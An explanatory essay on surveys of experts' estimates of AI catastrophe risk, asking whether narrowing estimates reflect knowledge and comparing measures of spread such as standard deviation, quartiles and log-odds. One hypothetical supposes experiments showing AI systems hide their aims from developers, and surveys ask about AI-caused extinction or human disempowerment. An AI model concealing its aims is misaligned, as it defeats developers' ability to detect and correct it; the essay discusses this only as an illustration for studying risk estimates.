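# Does agreement among experts on AI catastrophe risk show knowledge, and how should the spread of their estimates be read?

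## What does a survey of risk estimates measure, and what does it mean for the estimates to narrow?

For about a decade, researchers have surveyed specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) on how likely the technology is to cause human extinction or another catastrophe. Most respondents give a single percentage, which people in the field call p(doom). "Doom" has no fixed meaning, and Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The answers also vary widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. If a later survey found the answers closer together, researchers might have learned more about the risk, or they might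 be repeating one another.

In a hypothetical survey, five experts put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 1%, 4%, 10%, 25% and 60%. Some years later, the same five give 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12%.

Experiments could have produced this change. Suppose the expert at 60% had believed that no test could catch an AI system that hides its aims from its developers, and the expert at 1% had believed that no system would hide them. Several laboratories then ran independent experiments and found that systems do hide their aims and that tests catch most of them. The expert at 60% lowered their estimate, the expert at 1% raised theirs, and the others changed theirs by less. The same change could also have happened without any experiments, if a well-known researcher had published a report that put the risk at 10% and all five experts had read it and moved their estimates to within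 two percentage points of 10%.

In the history with the report, everyone may have acted reasonably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes Haim Gaifman's formal notion of deference, in which you treat someone as an expert on a question if learning her probability leads you to adopt it, as most people do with a forecaster's 10% chance of rain. If five people each sensibly defer to the same author, their five matching estimates reflect only one person's judgment. Language models provide a similar real case. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers a survey question about extinction and cautioned that their answers are not independent judgments. The answers probably echo the models' training data, which include published polls of experts.

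### What one percentage contains

An answer of 10% in such a survey is a subjective probability, meaning the expert's own degree of belief. Philosophers have long explained the idea through betting. An expert at 10% regards ten cents as the fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if the event occurs, and would be equally willing to buy or sell it at that price. But nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar bet by a man in Britain, who stood to win a million pounds if the world ended during the solar eclipse of August 1999. Its *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* add that a bet on an event nobody can verify cannot reveal what the bettor believes. One solution is to define the probability by the price a person regards as fair, whether or not she ever bets, so that a survey answer can report that price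 without any money at stake.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and for the five experts it is 10% in both surveys. The mean, the sum divided by the number of answers, falls from 20% to 10%. Most of that fall comes from the expert who began at 60%, but the first median would have been the same if she had said 11% or 99%. The quartiles cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers, and the interquartile range is the gap between the two quartiles. It narrows from 21 percentage points in the first survey (4% to 25%) to 2 points in the later one (9% to 11%).

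The mean is usually higher than the median in this field because many estimates are close to zero, and estimates can be much higher than that but can't be negative. Forecasts of dates are skewed in the same way. In an older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because respondents couldn't choose a year in the past but could choose one as late as 5000.

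Calibration is a different statistic, which measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. An expert is well calibrated at 10% if about ten of every hundred events she gave that probability happened. Calibration describes her record across many forecasts, so it can't be measured for her extinction estimate alone.

The interquartile range measures how much experts' estimates differ from one another. Readers often misread it, probably as a measure of how uncertain each expert is. A person may find a whole range of betting prices acceptable but write down one figure from the middle of it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the danger at 10% to 20%, and Scribner quotes him as saying that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". On a questionnaire, his guess would look the same as an estimate from a careful model.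 The survey team would receive the same five numbers whether all five experts in the later survey were sure of their answers to within a percentage point or each thought anything from 1% to 50% defensible.

The spread of the answers also doesn't show how far they are from the truth. If every answer in the later survey were 30 points higher, the panel would range from 38% to 42%, but the interquartile range would still be 2 points. An error that all five respondents share doesn't change the gaps between their answers. A survey that collects one number from each person therefore measures the spread of the answers, but not how unsure or how wrong the respondents are.

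Survey designers can learn something about each respondent's own uncertainty by asking for more than one estimate. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. In one group the median answers were 2023, 2048 and 2080, so the typical respondent seems to have allowed for more than half a century of uncertainty in their own forecast. The standard deviation of the 50% years in the same group, which measures how much respondents differed from one another, was 166 years. Neither figure measures how far the forecasts were from the truth, and no extra question could have measured that.

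Some of the least certain people also drop out of the statistics because they give no estimate. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors answered between 60% and 80%, others thought the risk was low, and others said too little is known to make any estimate. The measured spread leaves out this last group, though their refusal is surely evidence about the state of knowledge.

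### Ways for estimates to narrow

Estimates can only narrow if they concern the same event. The research group AI Impacts has asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives three versions of the question, one of which sets a limit of 100 years. A panel at MIT used a much lower threshold, which IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports as more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. If one person answers 10% to the AI Impacts question and another answers 10% to the MIT question, they have not agreed, because they are estimating the probability of different events.

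Sometimes a survey's number is a forecast of other experts' opinions rather than the probability of an event. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of a standing panel what share of their fellow members would later judge that AI had progressed rapidly, and first reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. A comment under *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* records the correction.

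Even when the event is held fixed, "narrowing" can describe several different changes. The most familiar is a fall in spread between survey years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reused almost all the questions from its 2016 and 2022 surveys, which makes comparison possible, but each survey draws on a new sample of authors.

The spread can also narrow between rounds of one survey. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see how their peers reasoned, and may then revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results of the MIT panel, which had 272 members and went through three rounds. If few people drop out, any narrowing between rounds comes from individuals who changed their answers, and an analyst can see who changed and in which direction. The analyst still can't tell whether they changed their answers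 because of a good argument or because they saw the group's average.

Finally, the estimates of two groups that disagreed may move closer together. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A gap between medians can close while individuals disagree as much as before. Suppose three sceptics say 1%, 2% and 3%, and three worried experts say 40%, 50% and 60%. Later, the members of each group say 1%, 20% and 60%. The medians were 48 percentage points apart and are now both 20%, but the six answers still range from 1% to 60%, and the members of each group disagree more with one another than they did before.

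Estimates can narrow because different people answer the survey, even if nobody changes their mind. For example, the five experts might all keep their first estimates, but the one at 60% leaves research to campaign against AI, and the one at 1% decides the question is silly and stops replying. The remaining answers are 4%, 10% and 25%, so the range shrinks from 59 points to 21 and the mean drops from 20% to 13%.

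The spread of estimates in a real survey could easily narrow because the mix of respondents changed. For its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) adds that the researchers who ran the survey think it probably underrepresents staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at these venues. If such people hold unusually high or low estimates, their gradual departure would narrow the spread. The choice of respondents can also greatly affect how high the estimates are. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience's median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)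 attributes the difference partly to the self-selected audience, but also to changed wording, the use of answer bands and the years between the surveys, so the comparison cannot show how much selection contributed.

### Why nobody can mark the answers

A single forecast of a 10% chance of rain cannot be right or wrong. But weather forecasters make many forecasts, so an evaluator can take all the days on which a forecaster said 10% and count how many were wet. This tests calibration, which Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes as a property of a forecaster's overall policy rather than of any individual estimate. Calibration is only part of skill. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Another who says 80% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one is badly calibrated,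 but their forecasts are always closer to what happens.

Human extinction can happen at most once, so estimates of its probability can be scored against only one outcome. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. If people are still here in 2100, an expert who said 1% scores 0.0001, one who said 10% scores 0.01 and one who said 60% scores 0.36. The lowest estimate gets the best score, whatever the reasoning behind it. Extinction would reverse the ranking, but no one would be left to calculate it, though there might be survivors if the question also includes permanent disempowerment. Neither outcome could disprove an estimate of 10%. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse,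 according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof.

A good record on other questions may not make up for the missing test. A Metaculus employee argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities let the public track who predicts AI progress accurately. That seems right for progress, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, doubt that the skill carries over to extinction, which resembles nothing that any forecaster has a record on. They also imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from Brier scores which is better. The figure is so large partly because they give the two forecasters different sets of events. On the same events, a rough calculation gives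 about a hundred thousand, still far more than anyone's record contains. In a 2026 repost, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they judge current estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024.

To avoid waiting for outcomes, researchers have tried scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's answers, which is called reciprocal scoring. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment in which people scored this way were clearly more accurate than people who merely introspected, and not significantly less accurate than people scored against actual outcomes. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters in the top fifth at predicting others put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, and those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests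 that the better predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best. But a person with typical views will also predict typical views well without understanding anybody's argument. The score measures closeness to the other forecasters, whose answers still need an independent check.

Whether a narrow range of estimates is close to the truth depends on what "truth" means. If it means the outcome, the truth is either 0% or 100%. A panel whose estimates lie between 8% and 12% is at least 8 points from 0% and 88 from 100%, and it could get close to the truth only by moving away from 10%. Anyone who takes agreement at 10% as a sign of knowledge must therefore be judging the estimates against the probability that the best use of the available evidence would support. The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends such evidential probabilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes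 his remark that present evidence may count strongly against a hypothesis even though everyone is irrationally certain of it. By this standard, all five experts can be wrong today, before the outcome in 2100 is known. Other philosophers, including James Joyce, doubt that evidential probabilities exist, and Williamson declines to offer a procedure for measuring them.

The forum post *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that another year without catastrophe is about equally probable on the alarming view and on the reassuring one. By Bayes' rule, a person's new odds equal her old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. On the post's argument, this ratio stays close to 1, so everyone roughly keeps the odds she started with and the evidence does not single out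 one number.

An expert on the invented panel who starts at 60% needs evidence 13.5 times as probable if there will be no catastrophe as if there will be one to come down to 10%. An expert who starts at 1% needs evidence 11 times as probable if there will be a catastrophe as if there will not to rise to 10%. No single finding can be both kinds of evidence for people who interpret it in the same way. The laboratory experiments could bring the two experts together only because the two had started with different expectations about hidden aims, and each saw a result that was more likely on the other's view. The post's conclusion holds to the extent that AI research produces no results of this kind, which would appear before any catastrophe and be more likely on one of the two views, alarming or reassuring, than on the other. The post gives a reason to expect few such results, since the two camps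 may interpret the same discovery in opposite ways, but it does not establish that there are none.

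## How far apart are the estimates of AI risk, and have they drawn closer?

AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk are very far apart, and the published figures do not show that they have drawn closer. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the middle 90% of answers to the main extinction question ranged from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk. The next survey, in December 2024, had a higher median, but its published results do not show whether the spread grew or shrank.

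The AI Impacts surveys are the best source for checking whether estimates have drawn closer, because they repeat their questions. Katja Grace, who leads the project, ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The samples have varied more than the questions. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, when the project began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two.

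The table compares the two latest surveys with three from 2026. The December 2024 figures come mostly from Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site. The last row covers the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel whose ninth wave of questions appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| Survey and fieldwork | Who answered | Event and horizon | Median | Mean | Spread and shares |
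|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, autumn 2023 | 2,778 authors at six AI venues (15% response); 1,321 answered this question | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment; no date | 5% | 16.2% | Middle 90% from 0% to 70%; standard deviation 23.0 points |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 authors at six AI venues (10% response) | Same question | 10% | 18.3% | Quartiles about 1% and 25%; over three wordings, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% at least 25% |
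| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 attendees of a summit who agreed to publication | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | 34.1% | Quartiles 14% and 50%; standard deviation 24.2 points |
| Harvard audience, March 2026 | 89 of about 180 people at a public event, before the talk | AI Impacts question, assuming AI companies go largely unimpeded; no date | 40–60% band | 50.5% | 57% gave at least 40% |
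| LEAP wave 9, May to June 2026 | AI experts on a standing panel | AI directly causes a catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years; by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | – | – |

### What changed between 2023 and 2024

The median answer to the AI Impacts question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by only 2.1 percentage points. A few people could have caused the doubling, because many respondents give round numbers. AI Impacts reports that the 45th percentile of the 2023 answers was also 5%. If nobody answers between 5% and 10%, the median is 5% when 49% of respondents say at least 10%, and it jumps to 10% when 51% do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023, depending on the wording of the question. In December 2024, the share was 51% across the three wordings combined.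 It may therefore have grown by about 13 points or hardly at all.

The wording of the question can move the median as much as the change in survey year did. AI Impacts randomly gives each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. In 2023, two versions had a median of 5% and the third had a median of 10%, although the same population answered all three in the same weeks. The project presents these results as a sign of robustness, which seems fair for its claim that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5% or more. But they also make a trend harder to measure, because the median doubled between versions with no change in the evidence.

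The 2.1-point rise in the mean is also weak evidence that average opinion in the field changed, because it is hard to distinguish from chance. If about half of the 2024 respondents received the main version, as in 2023, and their answers varied as much as the earlier ones, the rise is roughly twice its standard error, the typical error from surveying a sample instead of everyone.

The respondents may have changed as well. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%, and people from different places answer differently. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that Asian respondents to the 2016 survey expected machines to outperform humans at every task in 30 years, while North Americans expected it in 74. In 2023, people with a first degree from Asia gave higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment, and they were 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond. If more of them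 replied in 2024, the estimates could have risen without anyone changing their mind.

Critics of the surveys have usually worried instead that people who work on AI safety may be especially keen to take part. AI Impacts has a good answer to this for the 2023 median. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had thought little or very little about it gave the same median of 5% as everyone else. The invitation also described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, so most people probably didn't know the survey would ask about extinction.

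The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023, even though the date by which they gave a 50% chance of machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2061 to 2047, according to Portfolio. The medians fit at least two explanations. Researchers may think the danger has little to do with the date. Or 5% may be what many people write when they mean "unlikely, but not negligible", in which case the number would change little in response to new information.

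### Whether the spread fell

Testing whether the estimates have drawn closer requires the same measure of spread for both years. Kauk reports a standard deviation of 23.0 points for the 2023 answers. Portfolio does not report one for the December 2024 answers, but it gives the mean and two shares, which limit what the standard deviation could be.

Across the three wordings, 49% of the 2024 respondents gave less than 10%, 25% gave at least 10% but less than 25%, and 26% gave 25% or more. The mean was 18.2%. The standard deviation would be smallest, at about 8 points, if the first group had all answered just under 10%, the second just under 25%, and the third about 27%, the figure needed to produce that mean. It would be largest, at about 32 points, if the first group had all answered 0%, the second 10%, and the third had divided between 25% and 100%. The actual figure surely lies between these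 extremes, but so does the 2023 figure of 23 points, so the published numbers are compatible with a large fall, no change or a considerable rise in the spread since 2023.

The quartiles also don't show whether the estimates have drawn closer. In the figures Hanania cites for December 2024, they were about 1% and 25%, so the interquartile range was about 24 points. Kauk's summary of the 2023 answers describes the middle 90% instead of the middle half. Based on that summary, the shares and the standard deviation, the upper quartile for 2023 could have been anywhere between 10% and about 50%, so the interquartile range could have been much smaller or much larger than 24 points.

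Researchers can also measure spread in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1−p), where p is the probability. On this scale, equal steps multiply the odds by the same factor. The 2024 quartiles are about 3.5 units apart, so the odds at the upper quartile are about 33 times those at the lower one. For 2023, the standard deviation in log-odds can't be calculated unless the analyst changes some answers, because at least one respondent in twenty said 0%, and the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. The direction of the change in spread could also depend on the scale. If everyone doubled their odds, answers of 1% and 20% would become about 2% and 33%. The gap between them would grow from 19 to 31 percentage points but stay the same in log-odds.

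The gap between the mean and the median shows how lopsided the answers are, but it is a poor measure of their spread. Its fall from 11.2 points in 2023 to 8.3 in 2024 is therefore little evidence that the estimates have drawn closer. If half of a panel said 0% and the other half said 100%, the mean and the median would both be 50%, even though the panel would be as divided as possible.

The published figures don't show whether AI researchers' estimates have narrowed or widened, in either percentage points or log-odds. Comparing the quartiles and standard deviations of the individual answers from 2023 and December 2024 would show whether the spread has changed. Kauk notes that the 2023 answers are on the Open Science Framework, a public archive.

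Even a clear fall in the standard deviation might not mean that views had drawn closer, because a few people not replying can also cause one. The highest 5% of the 2023 answers were all 70% or more. If the people who gave them had ignored the invitation, the standard deviation would have dropped from 23 points to below 20, while the median would still have been 5%. AI Impacts' checks on who replies mostly concern the median, which a few missing answers would hardly change. The standard deviation depends much more on people with extreme views, and some of them could easily have been lost when the response rate fell by a third.

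The clearest narrowing of estimates is among language models. In Kauk's survey of them, the answers varied a fifth as much as the researchers' answers had in 2023. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among those released from that date on. The newer models also stated more uncertainty, giving higher upper limits when Kauk asked for a 90% interval around their estimates. Kauk suggests that newer models may share more training data, including published estimates, or similar alignment methods (the training that shapes how a model behaves). About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

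### Why the other surveys do not extend the series

The risk did not rise and fall as the medians in the table do when put in order of date, because each of the 2026 surveys asked different people about a different event. The medians go from 5% to 10%, 25% and about 50%, a tenfold increase in two and a half years. The next one, from LEAP, drops to 10% or 2% within three months.

The February 2026 survey polled attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and the study of existential risk. People who consider the risk negligible seldom make a career of reducing it, so a high median is to be expected from this group. The question also differed from the one AI Impacts asks, because it covered extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100. One respondent explained that most of their probability came from the effects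 of technological advance, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One didn't count a future in which humans' considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed.

Despite their shared concern, these 59 leaders disagreed with one another about as much as AI researchers do. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine of them gave 70% or more. The standard deviation of their answers was 24.2 percentage points, close to the 23.0 points among researchers in 2023. Compared by quartiles, the leaders were more spread out than the researchers of December 2024 in percentage points but less spread out in odds. The leaders' upper and lower quartiles were 36 points apart, compared with about 24 for the researchers, but the odds at the leaders' upper quartile were only about six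 times those at the lower, compared with 33 times for the researchers.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the LEAP panel surveys its members every month, including AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters. In wave 9, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked for the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Members answered under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, and the medians were 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute's account of the wave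 gives no quartiles, so it doesn't reveal how far apart the members were. In their written reasons, some members expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before a catastrophe could reach the 10% threshold, while others were less confident of this.

The LEAP and AI Impacts events each include outcomes that the other excludes. If AI systems took permanent control of the world without killing anyone, that would count as severe disempowerment for AI Impacts but not count for LEAP. An AI-made pandemic that killed 15% of humanity, after which societies recovered, would count only for LEAP.

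The LEAP figures are also conditional on the pace of progress, whereas respondents to AI Impacts must weigh fast and slow progress themselves. Suppose two experts both put the risk at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. One gives rapid progress a probability of 20%, and the other gives it 60%. If these are the only two possibilities, their overall estimates are 3.6% and 6.8%. These estimates would converge if the experts came to agree about the pace of progress, even if neither had learned anything about how dangerous AI would be at a given pace. If a survey collects only overall estimates, readers can't tell whether they converged for this reason or because views about the danger itself changed.

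In the same LEAP wave, experts' estimates depended strongly on the size of the event. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median was 1% or 5%, depending on the scenario. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study of 272 experts, also used a relatively low severity threshold and looked only five years ahead, so its high probabilities are weak evidence about extinction risk.

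Speakers who quote these surveys often leave out the definitions. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median view in the AI Impacts survey as "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all if we keep building it". The survey question also covers disempowerment, which need not kill anyone, and it isn't conditional on continued development.

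Some recent surveys of researchers don't ask for probabilities. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes to a range of issues. Portfolio describes a survey of this size in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This result is compatible with the AI Impacts median, since a person can put extinction at 10% and still worry more about something that seems nearly certain, such as a flood of false information. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether an AI system that can improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30.4% found this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. One researcher may call a 5% chance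 "very plausible" and another may reserve the phrase for 50%, so these answers can't show whether probability estimates have drawn closer.

### Fresh samples and standing panels

AI Impacts surveys a new sample of authors each time, while LEAP keeps the same panel. New samples reflect changes in who works in the field. A fixed panel can better detect whether particular people have changed their minds, with fewer respondents.

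Surveying the same panel twice can measure a change in the mean much more precisely than surveying two fresh samples, because comparing each person with themselves cancels out lasting differences between people. Suppose n people answer each survey and σ is the standard deviation of their answers. With fresh samples, the standard error of the change in the mean is σ√(2/n). With a panel, it is σ√(2(1−ρ)/n), where ρ is the correlation between people's first and second answers. With 300 people, a standard deviation of 23 points and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is about 1.9 points for fresh samples and 0.8 for the panel.

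A panel also shows which people changed their answers. At the Harvard event, the organisers matched the answers that 89 people gave before and after a talk on the danger of advanced AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Two separate samples could have shown that rise, but not that 54 people kept their answers, 29 raised them and 6 lowered them, or that none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. Even over one evening, though, another 40 people answered only the first survey and 24 only the second. Over several years, a panel has many more chances to lose members whose views differ from the rest.

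Following the same people from one round to the next can also mislead. If respondents are partly guessing, someone who said 60% in the first round will probably say less in the second, and someone who said 0% can only stay there or go up. An analyst who follows only the people who started at the extremes will see them move towards the middle and may conclude that the panel is converging. But other members' answers may have moved to the extremes, leaving the spread of the whole panel unchanged. A test for narrowing has to compare all the answers in one round with all the answers in the other.

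A survey can combine the two designs. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers that contacted both new people and earlier respondents, which its authors believed was a first for forecasts of AI progress. If only the returning respondents' estimates draw closer together, the change probably comes from having taken part before or from who agreed to return. If the estimates in both groups draw closer by a similar amount, opinion in the field has more likely changed.

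To show that the spread of LEAP members' estimates has narrowed, the institute would have to repeat the wave 9 question and compare the answers of members who responded both times. It would also have to allow for the passage of time, because by 2028 members will know much more about whether AI progress will be rapid by 2030. A scenario that many of them had to imagine in 2026 may by then describe the world around them, or they may have ruled it out.

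## Which measure of spread should be used?

The best measure of spread depends on what a reader wants to know. Percentage points show how much a disagreement matters for expected losses, and log-odds are better for comparing opinions about small risks. The choice of scale can change which of two panels is closer to agreement.

Suppose the three experts on panel A put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1%, 2% and 4%, and the three on panel B put it at 20%, 30% and 40%. Panel A's spread is narrower than panel B's on the first three measures in the table and wider on the last two.

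| Measure of spread | Panel A | Panel B | Wider panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range (highest answer minus lowest) | 3 points | 20 points | B |
| Standard deviation | 1.2 points | 8.2 points | B |
| Interquartile range | 1.5 points | 10 points | B |
| Upper quartile divided by lower quartile | 2.0 | 1.4 | A |
| Standard deviation of log-odds | 0.58 | 0.40 | A |

Each panel has only three answers, so the quartiles lie halfway between neighbouring answers, at 1.5% and 3% for panel A and at 25% and 35% for panel B.

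To calculate the standard deviation, an analyst subtracts the mean from each answer, squares the differences, averages the squares and takes the square root. Panel A's mean is 2.33%, so the differences are −1.33, −0.33 and 1.67 points. Their squares average 1.56, and the square root of that is 1.2 points. (Some analysts divide by one less than the number of answers, which gives 1.5 points here but makes almost no difference in a survey of hundreds.)

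To find the standard deviation of log-odds, the analyst converts each answer to ln(p/(1−p)) and then follows the same steps. Panel A's answers become −4.60, −3.89 and −3.18, and panel B's become −1.39, −0.85 and −0.41. The results are easier to interpret as multiples of the odds. Panel A's standard deviation is 0.58, and e to the power 0.58 is about 1.8, so a typical member of panel A gives odds about 1.8 times higher or lower than the centre of the panel. For panel B, the figure is about 1.5.

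### What each measure misses

The range depends on only two respondents, those with the highest and lowest estimates. It also tends to grow with the size of the survey, because a new respondent can extend the range but can't shrink it. A survey of 1,500 researchers will usually have a wider range than a survey of 15, even if both groups hold the same mix of opinions.

The standard deviation uses every answer, but it squares each answer's distance from the mean, which gives a lot of weight to outliers. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, yet the standard deviation was 2.6 percentage points. The highest answer in the tournament's first stage was 21.9%. If one of 88 forecasters gave that answer and the other 87 said zero, the standard deviation would still be about 2.3 points. The published figure therefore probably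 reflects one person's opinion more than the group's.

The interquartile range has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the answers. If 76 of 100 experts say 5% and 24 say 90%, both quartiles are 5% and the interquartile range is zero, although almost a quarter of the panel thinks catastrophe is very likely. If two more experts move from 5% to 90%, the upper quartile becomes 90% and the interquartile range rises to 85 percentage points.

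The ratio of the quartiles depends on whether the survey asks about extinction or survival. If panel A's members had estimated the chance that humanity survives, they would have said 99%, 98% and 96%. Their quartiles would have been 97% and 98.5%, and the ratio would have fallen from 2.0 to 1.02. Panel B's ratio would have been 1.15, making B the wider panel by this measure. The experts' opinions are the same in both versions, so an analyst who uses this ratio has to say which event it refers to.

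### Why low estimates look close together

Panel A's answers are close together in percentage points partly because they are low. If a set of probabilities has a mean of m, its standard deviation can't exceed √(m(1−m)). This is because each probability p lies between 0 and 1, so p² is at most p, and the mean of the squared answers is at most m. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, equals the mean of the squared answers minus m², so it is at most m − m², or m(1−m). A panel reaches this maximum only if every member answers 0% or 100%.

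The maximum standard deviation is about 15 points for panel A and 46 points for panel B. Neither panel comes near its maximum, because nobody on either panel is certain. The same argument gives a tighter limit that explains the example better. If nobody answers above some value c, the standard deviation can't exceed √(m(c−m)). Panel A's highest answer is 4%, so its limit is 2.0 points, and its standard deviation is 63% of that. Panel B's highest answer is 40%, so its limit is 17.3 points, and its standard deviation is 47% of that. Panel A is therefore more divided relative to the limit set by its highest answer.

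The limit affects comparisons over time. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the standard deviation was 23.0 points. If the mean in a future survey fell to 2%, the standard deviation could be at most 14 points, more than a third lower, even if the ratios between researchers' odds had not changed. An analyst who saw only the standard deviation might report growing agreement when the only certain change was that the average estimate had fallen.

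Log-odds have no such limits, since they run from minus infinity to plus infinity. An event and its opposite also have log-odds of equal size and opposite sign. A probability of 1% gives odds of 1 to 99 and log-odds of −4.60, and a probability of 99% gives odds of 99 to 1 and log-odds of +4.60. Log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of 50%. If panel A answers about survival instead of extinction, every log-odds value changes sign and the standard deviation is still 0.58.

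The plain logarithm of p lacks this symmetry. A move from 1% to 2% is a step of 0.69 on this scale, but a move from 99% to 98%, which halves the odds of the event, is a step of only 0.01. The standard deviation of panel A's plain logarithms is 0.57 when the question is about extinction and 0.013 when it is about survival. When all the answers are small, the plain logarithm and the log-odds are nearly equal, so the choice between them matters only when some people think the event is likely.

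### The tournament on a logarithmic scale

A logarithmic scale suits estimates of extinction risk because forecasters often multiply the probabilities of several steps, as the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. If each probability contains an independent error, the products tend to differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose two forecasters split a catastrophe into three steps, and one gives each step a probability of 10% while the other gives each 40%. Their estimates are 0.1% and 6.4%, a ratio of 64, although they differed by a factor of only four on each step.

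Common knowledge also puts no lower limit on the probability of extinction. By contrast, someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than several billion, so their guess can be wrong by at most about five orders of magnitude.

In a 2026 reanalysis, titotal converted the raw answers from the 2022 tournament to base-ten logarithms, so that one unit is a factor of ten. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest non-zero one. In percentage points, half of these estimates lie between 0% and 0.38% and appear on a chart as one clump at the bottom. On the logarithmic scale, estimates within the clump differ by many orders of magnitude.

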